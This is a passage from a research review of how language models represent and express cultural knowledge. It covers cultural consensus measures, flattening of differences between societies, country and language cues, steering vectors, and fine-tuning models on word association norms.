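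For each country and topic, they built one agreement matrix from the survey respondents and another from the models, and compared them in two ways. *Consensus consistency* is the share of questions on which the two groups' consensus answers match after rounding. The *difference in variance* is the share of agreement that the first eigenvalue accounts for among the models, minus the same share among people. A positive figure means that the models agree with one another more than people do.

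| Topic | Countries | Consensus consistency | Difference in variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corruption | less diverse | 0.88 | 0.121 |
| Corruption | more diverse | 0.80 | 0.228 |
| Well-being | less diverse | 0.36 | −0.305 |
| Well-being | more diverse | 0.44 | −0.031 |
| Science and technology | less diverse | 0.48 | 0.150 |
| Science and technology | more diverse | 0.36 | 0.202 |

On corruption, the models usually gave people's consensus answer but agreed on it more strongly than people did, which Pothugunta and Lalor call consensus inflation. On well-being, the models lacked the common pattern found among people in the less diverse countries. On science and technology, the models agreed with one another on answers that mostly differed from people's.

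The three results are not equally convincing. The well-being questions are about how often the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine, income or shelter, or felt unsafe from crime. These facts differ from family to family, so the theory's assumption that everyone shares one set of answers hardly applies. A model also can't know these facts about an unnamed person.

The low match on science is partly due to the scale. People rated statements such as "We depend too much on science and not enough on faith" from 1 to 10, whereas the corruption questions had four options. Being off by one point counts as a complete miss on both, though it is a much smaller error on the ten-point scale.

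Pothugunta and Lalor also measured agreement with correlations, which ignore the overall level of the answers. Someone who answers the five corruption questions 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 correlates perfectly with someone who answers 3, 3, 4, 3, 3, though one thinks corruption is rare and the other thinks it is common. The models' strong consensus may therefore be only about which groups, such as officials or journalists, are more corrupt than others.

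Individual models sometimes scored higher on competence than the average person but, as with typicality in word associations, a higher score means only that their answers were closer to the majority's. People scored highest on five topics, including migration, trust and social stereotypes. Larger models generally agreed more closely than small ones.

### Can prompts and models count as respondents?

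Under the theory, agreement is a sign of shared knowledge only if people answer independently. Sixty sets of answers from ten models are not equivalent to sixty independent respondents. Pothugunta and Lalor set the temperature to zero, so the six sets of answers from one model differ only because the prompts differ. The models are also related, since five of the ten are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, two are Meta's and two are OpenAI's. The models may therefore agree even if people in the country don't.

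Having too few independent respondents can produce a positive difference in variance even when nobody agrees. If people answered five questions at random, the first eigenvalue would account for about 27% of the variation among 1,000 people but about 44% among ten, because answers are more likely to correlate by chance in a small group. If each model's six answers were identical, the models would count as only ten respondents, and chance alone would create a difference of about 0.17. The differences for corruption and science are about that size. Chance matters less where people do share a pattern, so this doesn't refute the finding of inflated consensus, but a fair test would compare the models with equally small groups of people. Chance correlation can't explain the negative result for well-being.

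*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) shows the problem more clearly. One small Qwen model played four people from each of 20 countries and judged 310 moral dilemmas. The first eigenvalue was typically 23 times the second, and every country passed the test for a single culture. The paper takes this as evidence that the four share a coherent view. But any two of the four agreed on 95% of the dilemmas, and because one model wrote all the answers, that agreement could as easily reflect the model's own tendencies as a country's consensus.

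Variation between prompts is also a poor substitute for disagreement between people. The six prompts that Pothugunta and Lalor used differ mainly in their instructions, such as whether to think step by step, and there is no reason to expect a model's sensitivity to those instructions to resemble the differences between a farmer and a lawyer. *Repertoires, Not Scores* argues that some changes in a model's answers are a form of competence, since people also express different values in different settings. To separate these changes from instability, it proposes dividing the change in answers across meaningful contexts, such as advising a friend or an employer, by the change across incidental rewordings, such as moving brackets.

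It is safer to treat a model as one extra respondent among many people, as Pothugunta and Lalor also did when they measured competence. This shows how close the model is to a human consensus without assuming that models are independent of one another, but it can't show whether the model reproduces a population's variety. Models are still poor substitutes for a varied population. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) found that they do not reliably stand in for people from different cultures in rating material for safety.

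### Which countries resemble each other

A model could describe each country accurately and still miss how countries are related. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested this on eight models, using 170 countries and nine domains, including food, religion, holidays and currency. According to MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), a university article about the study, the researchers asked a model the same question about every country and recorded the probability it gave each possible answer. They then compared these probabilities across countries to map which countries the model treats as similar.

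Countries take the place of people in this version of the agreement matrix, and two numbers describe the map. *Effective rank* is the number of distinct patterns it contains. It would be close to 1 if every country had the same answers and close to 170 if no two had any in common. The *spectral gap ratio* measures how far the countries agree overall. It is high when they are alike and low when each differs from the rest. The two numbers together give four types of domain:

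| Example | Effective rank | Spectral gap ratio | Expected pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House numbers | low | high | much the same everywhere |
| Currency | high | low | each country has its own |
| Food | high | high | common staples, with regional variety |
| Religion | low | low | a few large blocks |

All eight models treated food as if it were as specific to each country as currency. MBZUAI reports that the researchers attribute this to models learning national foods as separate, stereotyped labels. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to *nasi lemak* for Malaysia and to *nasi goreng* for Indonesia (invented figures). The two lists of probabilities would barely overlap, so the countries would look unrelated, even though they are neighbours with similar cooking and both dishes are made of rice.

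The example also shows a limit of the method. It compares the names of answers, not their ingredients, so if a model named each national dish, the method would miss the connection between the two, even if the model could describe both dishes fully. The human evidence is also less detailed than the map. Eighty people from 16 regions ranked the nine domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries, which can't show whether people see regional clusters within a domain. They ranked convenience foods near the common end and national dishes, like currency, near the country-specific end. The models therefore seem wrong about everyday food, but it is less clear that they are wrong about national dishes.

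The internal vectors of language models suggest that they learn to group countries by region. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared these vectors for 75 countries in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. On average, the vectors for two countries in the same region were 72% to 81% as far apart as those for two countries in different regions. A model may represent Malaysia and Indonesia as similar and still give a different label for each when answering a question.

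Larger models did not do reliably better on the spectral measures. The 8-billion-parameter Llama beat the 70-billion one, and the old GPT-2 treated countries as alike in everything. The Llama models also did well at recommending recipes in 1,200 simulated conversations, which the researchers take as a sign that the measures predict practical usefulness. But people who read a sample of the conversations found the recipes repetitive and shallow. The study tested only six models, none of them large commercial ones, and only in English.

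### Everyday norms in 90 societies

The best evidence on flattening between countries in newer commercial models comes from Eriksson and colleagues, who studied norms of everyday behaviour. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated 150 scenarios, such as arguing at a party, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario combined one of 15 behaviours with one of 10 situations. The researchers gave four models the name of a society and asked them to estimate its average rating for each scenario. Because the models estimated an average, disagreement within a society can't explain their errors, though it can when a model gives one person's answer to a survey.

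| Model | Spread between societies, as a share of the survey's | Correlation with the survey across societies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Differences between societies were less than half as large in all four models' ratings as in the survey. Sampling error in the survey explains little of this, since removing it raises the ratio of model to survey differences only to between 0.47 and 0.54. A general tendency to avoid extreme numbers doesn't explain it either, because within a society the models' ratings varied more across scenarios than people's did.

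The low correlations are the more serious failing, because they mean that the models often failed to predict which societies find a behaviour more acceptable. The models did much better on kissing, flirting and swearing than on talking or reading a newspaper. GPT-5's correlation averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences when the behaviour is vulgar, which gives models more to learn from.

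The low correlations also make some flattening reasonable. Someone who knows little about 90 societies will make smaller errors by keeping the estimates close together. GPT-5's estimates correlated with the true values at 0.27, so their error would have been smallest with a spread 0.27 times the true one. Their actual spread was 0.49 times the true one, which is more than their accuracy justified. Both figures are averages over scenarios, so the comparison is rough. Stretching the estimates to match the true spread would make them less accurate.

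In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish flattening, where simulated countries differ too little, from caricature, where they differ too much. They found that standard measures of how well each simulated country's answers match the real country's barely detect either problem. Prompting the model with a detailed description of an imaginary person often scored best on those measures but flattened the differences between countries most.

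Eriksson and colleagues wrote their main prompts in English, then repeated part of the test for 16 societies in the languages of the original survey. GPT-5's spread rose from 0.46 to 0.58, a little over a fifth of the shortfall. Across the four models, prompting in the local language removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall, and the correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12. But when the researchers tested four societies in each of four languages, the added variation fitted the survey better in only two of the four models. Whether prompted in English or Arabic, no model reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

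They also measured the default profile by leaving out the name of the society. In three of the four models, the default ratings were closest to the ones the same model gave for the United States. In the fourth, the United States came second. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Britain were also close. But when the default ratings were compared with the real survey answers, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th out of 90. The Americans surveyed may not have been typical, since the samples were not representative and on average 70% of respondents were students. The default can also differ on value questions. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models told to answer as "a typical person" landed among the Catholic countries of Europe.

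Post-training, which follows a model's initial training and includes instruction tuning, may be one cause of flattening. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), which used WVS data from 12 countries, reports that general-purpose post-training makes flattening worse. Eriksson and colleagues could not tell whether their models lacked information about the societies or had it but did not use it.

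### Applying these methods to word associations

Consensus theory can handle open-ended questions, so a cue could in principle serve as a question and the response as its answer. But a cue has no single right response. *Danger* and *stop* are both ordinary responses to *red*, and the theory would treat at least one of them as a wrong guess.

Agreement between people would also be too low. In the survey by Garimella and colleagues, an average of 24% of people gave the most frequent response to an older cue and 7% gave the third most frequent. If 12% gave the second, two people would give the same response only about 8% of the time (0.24² + 0.12² + 0.07², plus a little for rarer words). With thousands of possible responses, guessing hardly matters, so average competence would be about 0.28, the square root of 0.08. Romney and colleagues did not calculate sample sizes for competences below 0.5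 because they doubted that the theory applies below that level.

Researchers could instead ask people whether others in their country link *red* with luck. This question has a shared answer, but it measures people's knowledge of their culture rather than their own associations. Researchers could also allow for several groups with different answers. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) addresses this case.

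The Small World of Words (SWOW) was not designed for an agreement matrix either. Each volunteer sees 14 to 18 of more than 12,000 English cues, so only about one pair in fifty would share even one cue. Kent and Rosanoff's design, in which all 1,000 people answered the same 100 cues, would work much better. A modern version would need to be repeated in each country.

A simpler way to check for flattening within a culture is to compare how often two people give the same response with how often two of a model's replies match. The existing norms already supply the human data. For *beach*, 47% of people answer *sand*, so two randomly chosen people both say it about 22% of the time (0.47²). Qwen answered *sand* every time at temperature 1, so any two of its replies match.

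Researchers could test for flattening between cultures by dividing the difference between a model's American and Chinese associations by the difference between Americans' and Chinese people's responses, much as Eriksson and colleagues did for norms. Small samples would exaggerate the difference between the human groups, so the model would seem to flatten a difference that was partly noise. To correct for this, researchers could split each country's respondents into two halves, measure how much the halves differ by chance, and subtract that from the difference between countries before judging the model. The spectral method would be harder to transfer because SWOW has finished word association norms for six languages, far too few to check a map of 170 countries.

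## Do models hold other cultures' associations that they do not show by default?

Most pumpkins in Japan are green, and Japanese people learning English often describe pumpkins that way. When someone asks GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answers *orange*, but when the question is about pumpkins in Japan, it answers *green*. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* to show that a model can give an American answer even when it can also produce the local one.

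A model might answer *red* with *stop* rather than *luck* for three reasons. It may never have learned the link between red and luck, in which case no prompt will bring it out. It may have learned the link but not retrieve it because nothing in the prompt points to China, in which case a cue such as the name of a country should help. Or it may detect that the user is Chinese but not use this in its answer.

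Nobody appears to have tested these explanations on word association norms, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from names, facts, values and units of measurement.

### Naming the country

Veselovsky and colleagues gave seven models, most of them from 2024, questions with two possible answers, one American and one from Turkey, Russia, France or Bangladesh. For example, the model had to say whether George or Sergey is a common name "here". The researchers varied the language of the prompt and whether it began with a statement such as "I live in Russia". They then calculated

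explicit–implicit gap = (share of local answers in English, with the country named) − (share of local answers in the local language, with no country named)

The gap was 35 percentage points for Google's Gemma 2 9B and 22 for the 27B version. For Llama 3.1, it was 37 points at 8B and 20 at 70B. The largest gap, 68 points, was for Aya 8B in Bengali, although Aya is designed for multilingual use. In the published version, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2026) report gaps of more than 10% in most of the models.

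The formula changes the language and the country cue together, so part of the gap could come from the models' better English. But when the researchers also named the country in local-language prompts, the models gave local answers most consistently, so the country cue has an effect of its own. Even one word from the culture, such as the name of a dish or a currency, sharply reduced the gap in every model and language.

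The models clearly held the facts in question, but those facts were easy. Choosing Ankara over Chicago after "I live in Turkey" requires only the fact that Ankara is in Turkey. A model could make that choice without having learned what Turkish people associate with *red*.

The results also show a weaker American default than one might expect. When the prompt named no country, Gemma 2 9B chose the local answer 55% to 62% of the time in the four other languages, and the American answer only 60% of the time in English. Guessing would give 50%. This model's main problem seems to be that it hardly uses the language of the question as a cue. When the prompt gave no cultural context, GPT-4o refused to guess on 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names.

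Naming the country has drawbacks in longer texts. Five models wrote 30 stories for each of 24 prompts. When the prompt named a country, the stories were more alike, and another model rated them as more stereotyped. The increase in similarity was small, from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o.

### Language as the only cue

People rarely tell a chatbot their nationality, but they do write in their own language. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether the language alone brings out local values. They asked six models, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, to imagine surveying ten random people about a topic and to write the responses. Another model labelled each response as for or against. The researchers then correlated the shares in favour with those in the World Values Survey.

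In Dutch, five of the six models matched American values better than Dutch ones. Three did so in Danish, and none did in Portuguese. In English, all six were closer to American values than to those of the countries where English is a native language.

Greater skill in a language didn't reliably help models match local values. Among the Gemma models, those with better scores on language tests matched better. Among the OpenAI models, this was true only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled models matched worse.

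A model's consistency, meaning how well its answers on a topic correlated when the researchers repeated the question, was a better predictor of its match with people. This is partly because random variation lowers any correlation. If a model's repeated answers correlate at 0.36, their correlation with a country's values can hardly exceed 0.6, the square root of 0.36, however much the model has learned about that country. The best match in the study was about 0.4. A poor match with Danes could therefore come from unstable answers rather than missing knowledge of Denmark. Which country a model matches best also depends on small differences, since most pairs of countries in the study correlated at 0.7 to 0.95.

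Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to word associations in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, in both English and Chinese, running each combination of model and language 100 times. In one of their eight tasks, the model chooses which two of three things belong together, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog. In earlier studies, East Asians more often paired things by relationship (the seagull and the sky), and Americans more often paired them by category (the seagull and the dog). A higher score means more pairs by relationship.

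GPT-4o scored 8.10 on average and ERNIE 6.04, so the American model had the more "East Asian" style. Averaged over the two models, language made no difference (7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English). Hu and colleagues suggest that the relations between these words are probably stable in the models whatever the language. But they also report that ERNIE's score was lower in Chinese than in English, and the scores for GPT-4o follow from the averages:

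| Model | English prompt | Chinese prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 7.30 | 8.90 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 6.78 | 5.30 |

In Chinese, GPT-4o's answers moved about 1.5 points towards the East Asian pattern, while ERNIE's moved about the same amount away from it, so the two changes cancelled out in the average. The relations between the words were not stable across languages in either model. The study tested only one model from each country, so it can't show whether other Chinese models behave like ERNIE.

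Hu and colleagues use the term "machine culture" for patterns like these, which follow neither the developer's country nor the language of the prompt. In some of their other tasks, direct questions failed to reveal any culture. When asked in English how often it would ideally feel various calm, pleasant emotions, ERNIE gave each one the top rating in all 100 runs. Hu and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a helpful, positive manner, though they tested no model without such training. They recommend association tests as a next step.

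### Separating cultural knowledge from skill in a language

A model that does badly on questions about Greece in Greek may know little about Greece or may be poor at Greek. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate these two causes in about 80 models and 13 languages. They asked general questions, which need no local knowledge, and culture-specific questions, both in English and in the local language.

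They couldn't compare the percentages of right answers directly because one set of questions might be harder. They therefore estimated a difficulty for each question and an ability for each model, type of question and language, using a standard formula from educational testing:

probability of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. The researchers then calculated

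knowledge gap = (local-language ability − English ability on culture-specific questions) − (local-language ability − English ability on general questions)

The second bracket estimates how much worse the model is at the language in general, so subtracting it should leave the effect of language on access to cultural knowledge. The table shows averages for languages grouped by how much digital text and data is available in them.

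| Languages | General questions | Culture-specific questions | Knowledge gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | 0.22 | 0.77 |

The models did slightly worse on culture-specific questions in Telugu and Nepali than in English, but the drop was much smaller than their general weakness in those languages would predict. The knowledge gap was positive for 98% of model-language pairs. For Chinese, it averaged 1.44 in models from China and 0.74 in the others. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash answered most culture-specific questions better in the local language even without the correction for general weakness in that language.

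Zhang and colleagues conclude that local languages give better access to cultural knowledge, and that poor language skills often hide this advantage. But translation could produce the same pattern. The general questions were translated from an English test into the other languages, while Claude Sonnet 4 translated the culture-specific ones from local languages into English. If translation makes questions harder, it lowers local-language scores on the general questions and English scores on the culture-specific ones. Both effects make the knowledge gap larger. Native speakers removed poor translations, which should reduce the problem but may not eliminate it. A fairer test would include general questions originally written in each local language.

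The result is consistent with the control by Dai and colleagues, in which Qwen matched Chinese associations less well in English translation, but that control has the same weakness. The questions were also multiple-choice and named the country, so they tested whether a model recognises a fact after a strong cue, not what it would produce without one.

### Working out who is asking

A model may still fail to use a cue that it can interpret. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) tested this with units of measurement in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*. In a typical example, the user mentions buying a thermometer from Fnac, a French shop, and then asks what temperature the thermometer in a photo shows. A French user would expect the answer in Celsius and an American in Fahrenheit. The model had instructions to suit its answer to the user's cultural background.

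In a separate prompt, the researchers asked the same model where the user was from. With one cue, the best model in each family identified the country about 80% of the time, and with two it was almost always right. Models chose the correct unit 30% to 60% of the time with no cues, because they can often guess it, but this accuracy improved much more slowly as cues were added. People who had lived in the countries chose the expected unit 91% of the time from the same two cues, so the conversations contained enough information to make the choice.

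A model that can name the user's country when asked may not infer it when the question is about a thermometer, so these results don't prove that the models retrieved the user's background and then failed to use it. The condition in which the user says "I am from France" is more informative because the model doesn't have to infer the country. The models did better in this condition but still made some errors, and Llama 3.2 still did badly. It may not have known which units each country uses, or it may have failed to apply that knowledge.

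Telling the models to work out the user's background before answering removed most of the problem. The best models then chose the unit at least as accurately as they had identified the country, while smaller models still had a larger gap between the two. The larger models therefore had both pieces of information and could combine them, but didn't do so reliably unless told to. Wedgwood and colleagues similarly found that GPT-5.4 predicted a country's answers about values better than it imitated them.

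The models' defaults were not consistently American either. With no cues, they most often declined to guess the user's country, and their most common guess was the United States. They gave prices almost entirely in dollars but mostly answered in metric units, which Americans rarely use. The default seems to depend on the topic, which is a reason not to infer a model's word associations from its choice of currency.

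In a small follow-up, Miao and colleagues translated the conversations about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese. They tested one model, Qwen3-VL 32B, which easily identified the user's country from the language alone. It still gave the price in dollars in 29% of the conversations with no other cue and in 5% of those with two other cues.

### Changing the vectors inside a model

Experiments with prompts show how a model's answers depend on its input. Researchers can study the steps in between by changing the computation itself. A language model processes text in a series of *layers*, each of which updates a vector for every token. If a researcher changes one vector and nothing else, any change in the answer must result from that change.

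Veselovsky and colleagues did this with Gemma 2 9B, using *activation patching*. They gave the model an English question with the options "(1) George" and "(2) Sergey", which it would answer with 1. They also gave it the Russian version, with the options labelled A and B, and saved the vector of the last token at one layer. Then they ran the English question again and replaced the English vector at the same layer with the saved Russian one.

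When they did this in an early layer, the answer stayed at 1, because later layers restored the information from the English question. In a late layer, the model answered with a letter, copied from the Russian question. But between about layers 23 and 30, the probability of answering 2 rose. The English question has no option B and the Russian one has no option 2, so the vector must have carried something more general than a finished answer, such as a preference for the Russian option. Vectors from prompts that named the country had a stronger version of the same effect in the same layers.

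The researchers then looked for a single direction that makes answers local. They ran many questions with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" and calculated

steering vector = (average vector with the country named) − (average vector without it)

To steer the model, they added a multiple of this vector at one layer while the model wrote its answer to a question that named no country. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B chose the local answer. The second column uses steering vectors calculated from English prompts, the third uses vectors calculated from translated prompts, and the fourth uses the average of the other countries' vectors.

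| Country | No steering | English vector | Translated vector | Other countries' average | Country named instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bangladesh | 62% | 66% | 78% | 68% | 88% |
| France | 60% | 64% | 67% | 64% | 90% |
| Russia | 55% | 78% | 74% | 69% | 86% |
| Turkey | 56% | 70% | 70% | 68% | 91% |
| United States | 60% | 74% | 74% | 66% | 90% |

Steering vectors transferred between languages, but unevenly. The English vector closed almost three quarters of the gap between no steering and naming the country for Russia, but only about a seventh for France and Bangladesh. Vectors also transferred between tasks. A vector calculated only from questions about names raised the share of local answers about cities from 43% to 67%.

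One of the two options was always American, so a steering vector might simply push the model away from the American answer. The researchers therefore repeated part of the test with options from several countries and found a similar improvement. The last row of the table also counts against that explanation, because adding the average of the other countries' vectors to English questions made American answers slightly more common. If the vectors only pushed the model away from American answers, those answers should have become less common.

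Steering also produced stories that were less alike than those the model wrote with the country named. A model acting as judge rated the steered stories less stereotyped and more faithful to the culture, but no readers from those cultures assessed them.

This is causal evidence that a direction inside Gemma affects which culture's answer it chooses, and that the model already holds the information needed to choose. It doesn't show that the model holds a culture's less obvious associations. Researchers could test that by adding a steering vector for China while a model ranks candidate responses to *red*. If words for luck and celebration rose above *stop* and *danger*, that would show the model had already learned the link. CultureSteer, Dai and colleagues' training method, can't settle this as easily because it trains on people's associations, which could teach the model the missing links.

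### Turning internal vectors into words

*Entangled in Representations* (Yu, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) introduces Culturescope, a method that tries to put into words what a model has learned about a culture. A steering vector changes a model's answer but doesn't reveal this knowledge. The paper applies Culturescope to three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Aya Expanse 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) and 14 cultures.

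The procedure has three steps. First, the model answers a question, such as where Greeks like to go on holiday in Greece. If it answers "Zakynthos", the researchers save the internal vectors of the answer's tokens at each layer, then add up the vectors for nouns and verbs to get one vector per layer.

Next, the researchers give the model a second prompt of lists of related items, ending with a placeholder, "x". They replace the placeholder's vector with the saved one, and the model continues as if the holiday answer were there instead of "x". It might produce *Rhodes*, *Crete*, *Athens* and *Istanbul*. Finally, they use a separate search model to compare each item with the original question, and keep the items that are more similar to it than average.

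The second step is like a word association test in which the cue is a vector rather than a word. Inserting random noise instead of the saved vector made the listed items less than half as similar to the question, which is causal evidence that the vector affects the list. Adding the lists to the question raised Llama's accuracy from 48% to 55%, while naming the culture in an extra instruction did not help.

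But the saved vectors come from the answer, not the computation that led to it. *Rhodes* and *Crete* may appear because the model associates them with Zakynthos, even if it didn't use them to produce the answer. Researchers would have to remove this information and check whether the answer changed to show that the model used it.

### How Culturescope scores flattening

Yu and colleagues also use the lists to measure *cultural flattening*, by which they mean that a model represents one culture through the traits of another. They start by calculating how often an item would appear for a country if it had no special connection with any:

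expected count = (number of items listed for the country) × (number of times the item appears for all countries) ÷ (number of items listed for all countries)

If the actual count is higher than expected, the item is distinctive of the country, and

distinctiveness = (actual count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

Otherwise, its distinctiveness is zero. The flattening score from country A to country B is the total distinctiveness, for A, of all items that are also distinctive of B.

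Suppose a model lists 100 items each for China, South Korea and Greece. *Chopsticks* appears nine times for China, six times for South Korea and never for Greece. The expected count is 100 × 15 ÷ 300 = 5 for each country. Its distinctiveness is (9 − 5)² ÷ 5 = 3.2 for China and (6 − 5)² ÷ 5 = 0.2 for South Korea. *Chopsticks* therefore adds 3.2 to the score from China to South Korea and 0.2 to the score in the other direction.

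The example also shows that a high score may not be a mistake by the model. People in China and South Korea both use chopsticks, and the formula includes no human data that could distinguish a real similarity from a false one. Yu and colleagues found strong connections from China to South Korea and from Iran to Azerbaijan, and both pairs are neighbours with much shared history. Few connections led to the United States or Britain, so the scores show little sign of an American default. But the researchers note that they designed the score to give little weight to items common to many cultures.

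They therefore looked for Western dominance in another way, with multiple-choice questions whose wrong options were right for other countries. Llama chose the answer of a country with a well-resourced language 19% of the time, compared with an average of 18% for each of the other wrong options. For Qwen, the figures were 20% and 16%. When the models answered wrongly, they also gave the options from well-resourced countries more *attention*, the weight a model puts on earlier tokens when it updates a vector. The researchers didn't change the attention to see whether the answers changed, so this is a correlation. The well-resourced group also included Algeria, China, Iran and Mexico, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a Western one.

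Culturescope offers some evidence that the models lack cultural knowledge. They produced few items for Assam, Azerbaijan and Ethiopia, and were less accurate on questions about cultures with low-resource languages. Yu and colleagues think the models hold too little information about these cultures for bias to be the main problem. If so, cues and steering will do little to improve the models' associations for these cultures.

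### Emotion words in English and Chinese

Individual positions in a model's vectors are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate program that rewrites a vector as a combination of thousands of *features*, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features each respond to a single recognisable idea.

In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such features to compare emotion words in English and Chinese. They started with 26 emotions, such as joy, and took words for each from large databases of human associations. They ran the words through Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B and recorded which features became active. For each emotion, they kept up to ten words whose features were most similar to those of the emotion's name. All the features that these words activated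 made up each language's "emotion space".

They then reduced the features of 9,215 English and 6,780 Chinese words to three dimensions. Each dimension correlated with people's ratings of how pleasant and how stirring the words are. In both languages, words for positive emotions lay near one another, as did words for negative ones.

This evidence is correlational, and some of the correlation follows from the method. The program that produced the three dimensions also used the emotion labels, and a label such as *joy* already indicates that a word is pleasant. The features are also less specific to emotion than the name "emotion space" suggests. In Gemma, the English space had 8,249 features and the Chinese one 7,947, each about half of the roughly 16,000 available.

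Wu and colleagues also report that they could predict people's ratings from the features, with some patterns common to both languages and others specific to one. When they changed emotion features while the models wrote, the emotional tone of the text changed accordingly. This is causal evidence that the features affect emotional expression, but it doesn't show that the models hold separate Chinese and American emotional associations with the same thing. To test that, researchers would need to find words that Chinese people and Americans rate differently, and check whether features active in only one language account for the difference.

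### Stereotypes that cross languages

A model that learns several languages at once may also mix their associations. In *Multilingual Large Language Models Leak Human Stereotypes across Language Boundaries*, Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2025) call it *stereotype leakage* when stereotypes from one language affect a model's associations in another. They surveyed people in the United States, Russia, China and India about how their society views 30 social groups, such as immigrants and housewives, on scales such as *cold* to *warm*. After quality checks, they kept 151 of 286 participants.

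They measured the same associations in three models, all now outdated. For example, they told GPT-3.5 to write a story about a group and choose one of two traits as its theme, or neither. For the model's associations in each language, here Hindi, they then fitted the equation

model in Hindi = *a*₁ × English speakers' views + *a*₂ × Russian speakers' views + *a*₃ × Chinese speakers' views + *a*₄ × Hindi speakers' views + *b* × associations of a Hindi-only model + constant

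If *a*₁ is clearly above zero, English speakers' stereotypes help predict the model's associations in Hindi, even after allowing for Hindi speakers' own. Cao and colleagues found this kind of leakage between all four languages, with no dominant direction. Positive, neutral and negative associations all leaked. GPT-3.5 leaked the most, and Hindi was the most affected language. Stereotypes about groups that are little known elsewhere spread from the language of the country where the group lives, so English was not the only source.

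Despite its name, the study doesn't show that associations moved from one language to another. The four populations' views correlated at 0.48 to 0.65, and as few as five people per language rated some groups. When a small sample measures Hindi speakers' views imprecisely, English speakers' similar views can supply the missing information, which would look like leakage. The Hindi-only model was also a version of BERT, much smaller than GPT-3.5 and trained differently, so it is a poor guide to what GPT-3.5 would have learned from Hindi alone. A causal test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on Hindi text and the other on the same Hindi text plus English text, and compare their associations in Hindi.

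## Does training a model on one culture's associations change its wider behaviour?

Researchers who give word association tests to language models usually assume, as psychologists do about people, that associations reflect something deeper than a habit of putting certain words together. Researchers can test this assumption in models in a way they can't in people, by changing a model's associations and seeing what else changes. If the model's associations and stated values have a common basis, training it on Chinese people's responses to *death* and *freedom* should also make its survey answers more like Chinese people's. If the associations are only a habit, its survey answers should change little.

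Dai and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both trained models on one culture's associations, and both report that the effects spread to values. But this further training, or *fine-tuning*, changes several things at once. A model trained on thousands of association lists gets better at writing such lists, and if the lists are in Chinese, it may also get better at Chinese. Studies therefore need controls to show whether the cultural associations caused the gains.

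### A matrix for each culture

CultureSteer, the method of Dai and colleagues, has two parts. The first is ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to follow a cue with the words people gave in response. The second is a separate matrix, or square table of numbers, for each of their four groups. The matrix acts on the model's final vector, from which the model calculates the probabilities of the next token:

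adjusted vector = *h* + ε × (*h* × *W*)

Here *h* is the original vector, *W* is the matrix for the chosen culture, and ε is a small constant, set to 0.001. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but suppose *h* is (2, 1) and multiplying it by the American matrix gives (−50, 200). The adjusted vector is then (1.95, 1.2). The adjustment depends on *h*, and therefore on the cue, whereas a steering vector adds the same amount whatever the prompt.

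The researchers choose a culture by selecting its matrix, so the test sentence doesn't have to name it. The table shows position-weighted recall at *K* = 20, with the results of a cultural prompt for comparison.

| Group | Llama, untrained | Llama, prompted | Llama, CultureSteer | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, prompted | Qwen, CultureSteer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 42.5% | 61.0% | 80.1% | 35.9% | 50.7% | 72.1% |
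| United Kingdom | 35.9% | 49.3% | 61.9% | 30.0% | 39.9% | 57.5% |
| Oceania | 33.7% | 45.9% | 58.8% | 28.4% | 37.6% | 52.2% |
| China | 24.0% | 29.8% | 33.5% | 24.1% | 42.8% | 58.8% |

CultureSteer did best in every row, though it helped Llama much less with Chinese associations than with English ones. Besides naming a culture, the prompt told the model that it was doing a word association task and should answer directly with the word. These were base models, so that instruction alone may have helped a lot. At *K* = 3, the prompt raised Llama's American score from 12.4% to 30.3%, a gain 70% as large as CultureSteer's.

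### How much of the gain is specific to a culture

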